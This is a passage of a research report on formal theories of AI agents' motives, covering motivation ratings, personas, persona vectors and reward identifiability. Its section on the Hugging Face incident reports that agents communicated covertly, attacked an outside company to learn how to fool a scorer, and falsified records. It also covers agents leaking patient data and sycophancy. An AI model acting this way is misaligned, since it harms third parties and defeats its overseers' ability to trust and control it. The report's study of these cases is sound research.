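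The models then did the tasks, and a language model judged the results on seven scales, including quality, completion and effort. Overall performance correlated at 0.33 with the ratings the models gave beforehand and at 0.41 with those they gave afterwards. Nahum and colleagues consider this comparable to the relationship in people. The ratings therefore account for 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in performance. The higher correlation is harder to interpret, because the models could see their answers by then and might have been partly rating those.

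An experiment on choice provides better evidence, because it didn't need a judge. Nahum and colleagues gave the models 1,500 pairs of tasks, twice each, and told them to choose one task from each pair and do it. They stopped the output once the model had chosen. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other, on average, in separate sessions. When it chose differently the second time, there was no significant difference between the ratings. So the ratings help to predict choices, although not always by much. If the smallest slope they report is in the usual units for a choice between two options, a 12-point lead would raise the probability of choosing a task only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

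They also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a short passage before the task. Promising $1,000 for success raised the ratings. Telling a model that the task was probably too difficult and that there was no point in trying hard lowered the ratings by more than the promise raised them. Models strongly avoided tasks with this discouraging message, and put in less effort and did worse when they had to do them. Encouraging messages had mixed effects on performance, although threatening to take money away generally worked better than offering it.

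The discouraging message practically tells the model not to try, so a model that had no motives and simply followed instructions would also do less work. The wording of the tasks creates a similar problem. People write about counting to a billion as a chore, so a model that imitates what people write would give the task a low rating. The task is also too long to finish, so a judge would give the result a low mark. Low ratings would then correlate with low marks even if motivation had no effect on performance. One could check this by comparing tasks that are equally difficult but differ in how interesting people find them.

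A survey of 162 people provides some evidence that the models' motivation ratings reflect human writing. Across 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what participants expected of a typical person and at 0.39 with what they expected of an AI system. For example, participants thought that a typical person would be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and that an AI system would not. The models' ratings for this task were high, even though they could not physically do it.

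Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation is a coherent construct that organises how language models behave, but they explicitly make no claim about an internal state. Their results support the more modest conclusion that a model's rating of a task helps predict how it will handle the task, which would be useful to someone assigning work to an agent. But this doesn't explain what the rating measures, so the rating is as much a black box as the need for competence. The five models were also much less capable than the best agents of 2026, which may respond differently.

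Su's results suggest that motivational wording may matter less when success is easy to verify. In 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks, incentives described in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62). A policy that allocated the agent's resources, such as computing power, raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Su argues that an incentive has to change what the agent can do or what it receives. By this standard, a promise of $1,000 that the model can never spend is not an incentive. Other researchers should check the result, because failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none, and Su elsewhere describes the preprint's empirical claims as coming from a simulation.

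### The same character in four conversations

A builder can also give a language-model agent a personality by describing it in the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) used prompts that made one of the Big Five traits high or low, for example by telling the model it was energetic, sociable and talkative. Each agent then had four kinds of conversation with a neutral agent: answering casual questions, arguing with a seller about a refund, agreeing on which artworks to rescue from a burning museum, and comforting someone who was upset.

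Han and colleagues chose these prompts partly because, in earlier work, the prompts had produced the intended scores on a short personality questionnaire. That is a weak test, since a model whose prompt describes it as talkative will presumably describe itself as talkative. Its behavior in conversation is more informative. A language model that judged the conversations could usually distinguish the high and low versions of a trait. The differences were clearest in the casual conversation and the museum task, and weaker in the refund dispute and the attempt to comfort someone.

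The prompt was the same each time, so a builder could not have predicted this pattern from a questionnaire completed beforehand. The questionnaire might have shown that one agent would be more extraverted than another, but not where the difference would appear. Han and colleagues cite a study by Reusens and colleagues in which models expressed their assigned personalities more consistently in structured tasks than in open-ended conversation.

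How stable a personality looks also depends on what one measures. In the casual conversation, the extraverted agents wrote 3.4 more words per sentence than the introverted ones. In the refund dispute, they wrote only 1.5 more. But the agreeable agents scored more than twice as high as the disagreeable ones for positive-emotion words in every conversation, and the scores hardly changed:

| Conversation | Agreeable agents | Disagreeable agents |
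|---|---|---|
| Casual questions | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| Refund dispute | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| Museum fire | 10.4 | 4.7 |
| Comforting someone | 10.3 | 4.7 |

An agent that sounds as cheerful in an angry dispute as when discussing its hobbies is consistent, but a person who did this would seem strange.

Han and colleagues interpret the variation using Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a range of momentary states. The average is stable, while goals, beliefs and feelings cause the states to vary between situations. On this view, an extravert who becomes businesslike in a negotiation is still an extravert, and so is a language model that does the same. This is reasonable, but if any variation counts as flexibility, no result could disprove the theory. A stricter test would repeat each conversation many times. If an agent was reserved in nearly every refund dispute and chatty in nearly every casual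 conversation, it would have a stable personality that depended on the situation. If it was reserved in half the disputes for no apparent reason, it would be unpredictable.

When an agent can do harm, the effect of context matters more. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in scenarios that contained no malicious requests. In one, an AI system called Lyra summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital. It has a tool for uploading files to an outside service, which would speed up the work but expose private data. They found that harmful choices of this kind were common across models. Their frequency varied with the motive in the scenario, and depended strongly on the persona assigned to the agent and on whether the situation was presented as real. Testing Lyra under one persona could therefore give a misleading idea of how it would behave under another.

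### Traits as directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for personality inside the model. At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers. Marks and colleagues report that researchers in 2025 found patterns in these numbers, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding such a vector to the model's internal state makes it show more of the trait:

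*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the model's internal state, *v* is the vector for the trait, and *α* sets how much of it to add. Suppose a state had only two numbers, (3, 1), and the vector for sycophancy was (0, 1). With an *α* of 4, the new state would be (3, 5), and the model would flatter its user more. A negative *α* would reduce the flattery.

Marks and colleagues describe other work that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activations with the Assistant character at one extreme, close to helpful professionals. Pushing the activations the other way seems to make the model stop identifying as an AI. Emotional conversations can also move a model away from the Assistant's end without anyone editing its activations, and it then behaves less like an assistant. The same axis exists in models that have had only pre-training, which suggests that post-training selects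 a character the model could already represent.

This research comes closer to a formal theory of personality than a questionnaire or a prompt does, because it gives researchers a quantity they can measure and change. It also helps with identifiability. If two models both praise a bad essay, researchers could check whether the sycophancy vector is active in each, or whether one just can't recognise a bad essay. But a vector does not explain when a trait will appear. To predict a conversation, a theory of persona vectors would need rules like Revelle and Condon's for how the user's words change the model's state. Marks and colleagues also warn that the patterns researchers can interpret may be mostly those the model learned from human text, in which case less familiar ones could go unnoticed.

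They are therefore unsure how much of an agent's behaviour its persona explains. They describe several views, which differ on whether anything besides the Assistant has goals:

| View | What has goals | What a full account of the Assistant would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters that the model simulates | Nothing about its goals |
| Router | The characters and, in a limited way, a mechanism that chooses between them | Why one character appears and not another |
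| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | The model itself, which uses the Assistant as a mask | What the model is really trying to achieve |

The router is the least obvious of these. If developers train a system to keep users talking, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would pursue attention even if none of its characters cared about it, and a personality test of any single character would not reveal this.

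An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the question is difficult. Marks and colleagues gave the model an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it came up heads, the model would have to solve a problem about dice, and if it came up tails, it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When asked to continue the message, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before post-training, the model typically gave each outcome about the same probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to come from the user. This counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view, in which the model just predicts what each character would say. But it isn't evidence of a hidden agent with different preferences either, because the Assistant already had this preference.

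The answer may change as developers train models more heavily. In *Persona selection model*, a shorter announcement of this work, Anthropic raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make AI systems less like personas. A reader discussing *The persona selection model* on LessWrong asked whether reinforcement learning might instead distort the existing persona. Marks and colleagues had not found their theory any less useful during 2025, when post-training increased substantially, but they call this an intuition, not a measurement.

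### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work on ExploitGym separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

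Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this seems to have been their main motive, ahead of stealing the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help each other.

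Hume's followers would recognise this explanation, which combines a desire to pass with a belief about how to do it. The belief turned out to be false. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. With the same desire and a true belief, they would have had no need to attack anyone. Even an exact theory of the agents' motives could therefore not have predicted the attack without also predicting how they would interpret a research paper.

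The explanation should be treated with caution, because written reasoning is a kind of self-report and may give an incomplete account of why a model acts. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. The agents under investigation had also learned to falsify parts of their records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands whose recorded results were false, though METR saw only small-scale tests of this technique. The agents seemed to make no effort to disguise their reasoning, which makes it more credible as evidence. METR suggests that they may have learned from training not to worry about a scorer reading it, but isn't sure.

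### Theory or better tests?

A general theory might still have predicted the kind of thing the agents would do. Bostrom's argument about common means implies that an agent trying hard to pass a test will often benefit from more information, more access and control over the scoring. One of METR's investigators wrote about the attack in Planned Obsolescence, and a reader of the essay suggested much the same explanation, that the agents communicated, hid information and influenced the evaluator simply because these were useful ways to complete the task. Such a prediction would have been a good reason to isolate the agents properly, but it would not have given anyone a reason to warn Hugging Face.

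It also doesn't explain why the agents behaved so differently. One agent made something close to an expected-utility calculation. It considered a more ambitious trip-wire that might have altered its score, but deleted it after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20 per cent. Another agent had promised to disable its own target program as an experiment, which would almost certainly have made it fail. It tried to delay, and a different agent pressed it, arguing that the results could save hundreds of others. It eventually seems to have agreed, out of a mixture of fairness and concern for the group. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong pointed out an agent that refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, and asked for the agent's name so that people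 could honour it.

A formal theory of these agents would therefore have to predict probabilities. Counting how often agents have acted a certain way might predict them just as well. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Anyone who had seen this once could predict, without knowing the agents' motives, that most would join a similar attack.

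There had been earlier signs. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the same kind of package store and were using it to leave each other messages. OpenAI investigated after an outage, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments the next day, and within about a day agents were communicating through the new store. METR did not assess how well OpenAI had investigated the earlier activity. But if OpenAI had done a short trial run with the new store and checked for messages between agents, it would probably have found the problem before launching tens of thousands of agents.

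Better tests could also separate the causes. OpenAI could rerun the experiment in a sealed environment and change one condition at a time:

| Change | What it would show if the cheating stopped |
|---|---|
| Give every agent a solvable task | The agents cheat mainly when they can't succeed honestly |
| Tell them exactly how scoring works | Their false belief about the scorer was essential |
| Keep them from communicating | They need encouragement or help from others |

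These tests would take far less work than a complete theory of what motivates the agents, and their results would be useful immediately. But they have to resemble the situations that matter. Chen and colleagues found that agents behave differently when a situation is presented as real, which is a reason to doubt results from an obviously artificial test. No one can test every situation, either. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and answering that requires some account of how their behaviour generalises.

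Such an account need not be a set of equations for drives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether a developer's planned remedy would address the cause. METR's own inquiry into the attack covered neither question. If training had taught the agents to get a passing score by any available means, replacing the impossible tasks would remove one occasion for cheating but leave the disposition intact. Replacing them might be enough if the agents cheated only because they could not pass honestly.

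## What would an adequate formal account have to do?

A developer needs a falsifiable account of an agent's motives to find out whether a repair has removed the agent's disposition to cheat or only one occasion for cheating. Researchers have not agreed on a standard for such accounts. This report draws the seven requirements below mostly from where existing accounts fail, and takes some from particular works.

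### Terms, goals and choices

An adequate account has to define its basic terms using measurable states or quantities. Luck and d'Inverno's formalism leaves motivation undefined, so it counts a machine as autonomous even if its only motivation is a "greed" label that does nothing. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has any. It notes that, until those definitions exist, researchers can still measure a system's time horizon, the difficulty of the tasks at which it succeeds about half the time. We could test an account's terms by having two engineers separately use it to calculate the strength of the same robot's hunger. If their results differ, the account fails.

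The account also has to explain how goals arise and end. This requirement comes from Luck and d'Inverno's 1998 specification, in which a goal lasts until the autonomous agent that generated it explicitly destroys it. Without a rule for ending goals, the tyre robot might stay at the charger with a full battery. The origin of a goal matters too. According to *Math for AI safety*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face adopted the goal of attacking it from another AI agent, not from a human. Anyone who assumed that agents adopt goals only from people would have looked for the wrong culprit. To test this part of an account, we could fit the robot with a larger battery and use the account to predict when it will start and stop charging. The account fails if its predictions are off by more than a margin set in advance.

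An agent with several motives needs a common scale to compare them, and Luck and d'Inverno provide one by giving every possible set of goals a single number. The agent must also avoid switching needlessly between tasks, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) relies on Bratman's intentions for this. An engineer can test whether a theory meets these requirements by changing details of a robot's program that shouldn't matter. For example, the program could record temperature in tenths of a degree, with any weights adjusted to match, and compare the robot's drives every second instead of every ten seconds. If the robot's priorities change, or it switches tasks ten times as often, its schedule depends more on the programming than on the theory.

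### What stays the same

Learning changes some of an agent's dispositions but not others, and an account has to specify which. Del Giudice describes a person who learns what hunger is for and starts to regulate their eating accordingly, though their hunger still responds to blood sugar and flavours in the same way. Learning can also create a motive. Luck and d'Inverno quote Sloman's remark that sometimes "a mere subgoal comes to be valued as an end", because the agent has lost the information about why it adopted the subgoal. A robot that used to visit a bay for its charger might keep visiting after the charger has gone. To test an account, the theorist could list the parameters that should persist, and engineers could measure them before and after a robot spends a month in a different factory. If any of them has changed, the account fails.

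A formal account has to represent personality as parameters that predict how an agent will behave in new situations. Otherwise the parameters may only summarise its past behaviour. The staff could test this by estimating each robot's parameters from its day shifts and using them to predict its behaviour on night shifts. The parameters add something only if these predictions are more accurate than a simple forecast that each robot will behave at night as it does on average by day.

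An account of artificial agents also has to cover agents that people can copy, edit or give another persona. A thousand copies of a language model start with the same weights but receive different tasks and messages. A developer can make one of them more sycophantic by changing its activations, and a prompt can make another introverted. The account has to distinguish motives that belong to the model from those that belong to a persona or a single run. Suppose a model refuses to upload patients' records and, under the account, the motive belongs to the model itself. Researchers could test this by giving the model several personas and repeating the request. If the refusal disappears with one of them, the account is wrong.

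### Many motives, one behaviour

The seventh requirement is identifiability. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's motives by working backwards from its behaviour to its reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many different reward functions fit an agent's behaviour, even if we know everything it would do in an environment and know that it acts optimally. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but the agent's actual motive may be different.

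Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the choice of unit. But very different motives can also produce similar behaviour. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes simulated agents that seek food although they get no reward for eating. They eat because it lets them keep moving through a wide variety of states and actions. Hunger would explain a log of their meals just as well. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that agents of this kind can perform as well as reward-maximising agents while behaving in much more varied ways. An observer who recorded all their behaviour might therefore be able to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

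With language models, the observer is often unsure of the agent's beliefs as well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer what an animal believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what it wants. A dog that heads for an unattended plate probably believes there is food on it. But if a language model uploads a patient's file to an outside service, it may want to expose the data, or it may believe the service is private.

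### A maximiser and a minimiser

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. The agent's behaviour is then *p*(*R*). Suppose we see an agent choose A over B every time. At least three descriptions fit:

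| Agent | Value of A | Value of B | How it chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | A |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Takes the lower value | A |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes A whatever the values | A |

The maximiser values A and gets it. The minimiser values B and consistently acts against its own interests.

Watching the agent in more situations would not help us decide between them. For any planner *p*, we can define a planner −*p* that does with each reward what *p* would do with the negative of that reward. It follows that

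(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

in every environment. However many choices we offer the two agents, they will always choose alike.

Preferring simpler explanations does not favour the maximiser over the minimiser, although the minimiser seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Putting a minus sign in front of each adds almost nothing to the program, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

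For people, simplicity may even favour the wrong answer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of human motives and irrationality has to include the size of every bias like this. An account that treats people as creatures of habit needs only a list of what they do, which is probably shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture, and all their results about simplicity depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. They conclude that we also need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about each other's motives.

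The difference between the maximiser and the minimiser matters to anyone who wants to edit an agent or help it get what it wants. An engineer might reply that they are the same program in different notation, since minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative. That reply works as long as nobody changes the program. But if the program stores both values and the engineer changes B's to 2, the maximiser switches to B, while the minimiser still takes A. If a developer instead improves the planner so that the agent always gets what it values most, the maximiser chooses as before, but the minimiser switches to B.

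### Adding assumptions and changing conditions

Most methods exclude the minimiser by assuming that the agent chooses optimally apart from some random error. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) warns that the standard assumptions of this kind are very simple and will be wrong in most real situations. Even a correct assumption can leave a parameter undetermined. A Clarion robot fits a tyre instead of recharging 73 per cent of the time if the tyre goal is stronger by 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1, or by 1 at a temperature of 1. We therefore can't tell from the log whether the robot has a slight preference that it follows steadily or a strong one that it follows erratically.

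Observers can learn more about an agent's reward by changing the conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents whose choices contain a particular kind of randomness. If we observe such an agent pursuing the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, we can recover the reward up to a constant.

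Changing the discount factor can help show whether a robot is rewarded for setting off to the charger or for arriving. In a simplified example, one robot gets a reward of 9 for setting off and nothing for arriving, while a second gets nothing for setting off and 10 for arriving one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 9 to both. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is still worth 9 to the first robot but only 5 to the second. If fitting a tyre is worth 7, the second robot will now tend to stay with the tyres. An engineer can change the discount factor in a robot that plans explicitly, but a psychologist can't simply reset a student's patience.

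*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether the observed agents or environments differ enough to identify the reward. It also shows that observers can sometimes train an optimal agent for a new environment without fully identifying the reward.

Knowing the goal isn't always enough for prediction, however. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants the best outcome for its patients. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Its owners now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two different sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects the treatments fit everything the AI has seen and done:

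| | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in training | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, under one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

The AI will prefer treatment 1 under one set of beliefs and treatment 0 under the other. Its goal and competence are the same in both cases.

Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest advantage that the AI could see in treatment 1 for patients on the drug:

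*P*₁(healthy pressure, success) + *P*₀(healthy pressure, failure) − 1

*P*₁ and *P*₀ are probabilities among the training patients who received treatments 1 and 0. In the example, the smallest advantage is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the AI might prefer treatment 0. But if blood pressure had been healthy in nearly all the training patients, the two probabilities could have been 0.7 and 0.5. The smallest advantage would then be 0.2, and we could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0. Prediction is therefore easier when the new condition was already common in training.

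Observers may also be able to work out the beliefs of agents that accept many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to extract an approximate model of the environment from such an agent's behavior. The model can be more accurate if the agent can achieve goals that take many steps. The method provides no useful guarantee for agents that can only achieve one-step goals.

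### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of asking which goal an agent has, researchers can pick a goal and measure how strongly the agent pursues it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single choice between *n* options, their measure is

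*G* = max *E*[ln *π*ᵦ] − ln(1/*n*)

Here *π*ᵦ is the probability of the agent's actual choice according to a model that pursues the goal with competence *β*. *E* averages over the agent's choices, and the maximum is over all values of *β*.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so *G* = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible, but so does a mouse that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give negative scores to agents that do worse than chance. That would separate the two mice, but it wouldn't show whether the mouse that runs away dislikes cheese or is a minimiser that likes it.

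The score also depends on what the researchers choose to measure. If they count the agent's own actions as possible goals, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation can get the highest score, as in Shah's construction. If they leave out the thing the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as proof that the agent has no goals.

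An agent may also fail because it lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities should make possible:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using measurements that contain random errors. A separate test measures how accurately it can estimate a block's height when that is its only task. If random towers average 14 cm and full use of this ability would give 18 cm, a model whose towers average 16 cm has a goal-directedness of 0.5.

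Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The scores for how fully each model used its abilities were fairly consistent across tasks, which makes this measure a candidate for a personality parameter, although agents have improved greatly since then. But the measure covers only the assigned goal, so it would not detect that an agent had some other goal or that it would attack another company to achieve the assigned one.

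Researchers can look for such things inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square. They also trained a small network to read the model's internal map of each grid from its activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many mistakes came from false beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal, though some matches may be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

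Arghal and colleagues have not yet shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves. When they replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, its choices changed only if they did so in every layer at once. In a purely behavioural test, they put a useless key in the grid. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Measuring only how often the model reached the goal would have missed this behaviour, because it succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time.

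*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states, partly because researchers end up looking for objectives that nobody has specified. If so, we can't expect a formal account to identify an agent's one true goal from data, but we can reasonably expect it to distinguish between motives whenever the difference would affect a prediction or decision someone has to make. A researcher could test this by simulating robots that follow the account, with known parameters, and giving their logs to a colleague. If the colleague can't recover the parameters closely enough to predict the robots' behaviour over the next month, the account fails even for agents that behave exactly as it describes.

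### How six accounts compare

The table scores the main accounts against the seven requirements. "In words" means an account covers the subject but gives no way to calculate the result.

| Requirement | Expected utility | Reward | Dynamics of Action | Cues-Tendency-Action model | Clarion | General Architecture of Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable terms | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
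| How goals arise and end | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | In words |
| Common scale without dithering | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | In words |
| What learning changes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | In words |
| Personality that predicts new conduct | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | In words |
| Identifiability | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Copies, edits and personas | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

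Some of these scores are debatable. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets us recover an agent's utilities from its choices between gambles, apart from the zero point and the unit, but only if the agent satisfies the axioms and chooses what it prefers. Expected utility does not get a "yes" for identifiability because the minimiser does not choose what it prefers.

In the Dynamics of Action, doubling all the instigating forces doubles all the tendencies if nothing inhibits them. The strongest tendency stays the strongest, so the agent's behaviour does not change. Observers could therefore estimate at most the relative strengths of its motives. Clarion gets a "no" because it has many more settings that can compensate for each other, such as the temperature and the goal strengths. A successful test on simulated agents would be a good reason to raise Clarion's score.

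The Cues-Tendency-Action model is the only model rated "yes" for comparing motives without dithering, because it doesn't need the lags used in the Dynamics of Action or the bonus Clarion adds to the current goal.

Del Giudice's General Architecture of Motivation has the richest account of where goals come from. It includes deliberate planning and the commands of others as well as emotions. But nobody can yet use it to calculate when a particular goal will end.

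Every account with equations partly handles copies, edits and personas, because a researcher can copy or change a parameter and calculate the effect. But none has a rule for which motives survive a change of persona.

### Which requirements matter for which purpose?

Someone who only wants to define strong autonomy needs clear terms and an account of where goals come from. The definition doesn't have to specify how an agent weighs hunger against achievement.

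A builder needs both of these in enough detail to program, as well as a way for the robot to compare motives without switching back and forth between them. Identifiability matters much less to a builder who programs the robot's drives directly, because she already knows them. If she trains the robot by reward instead, she has to find out what it learned to pursue, much as any other observer would.

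To predict behaviour, a formal account most needs to specify what changes with learning and to have parameters that still work in new situations. The shift manager doesn't need to know whether a robot is a maximiser or a minimiser, because both will be at the charger at the same time, but he does need to identify any difference that would show up when the factory changes its batteries or layout.

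Trust requires the most, because people may copy, edit or retrain the agent after a safety inspector has approved it. But the inspector may only need to know that a robot will never swing its arm while someone is standing beside it, rather than predict everything it will do. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one decision, whatever the agent believes, as long as its beliefs fit the evidence. That guarantee could be valuable if the decision they rule out is the dangerous one. However, their proof assumes that the agent competently pursues a known goal, which the inspector would first have to establish for a trained robot.
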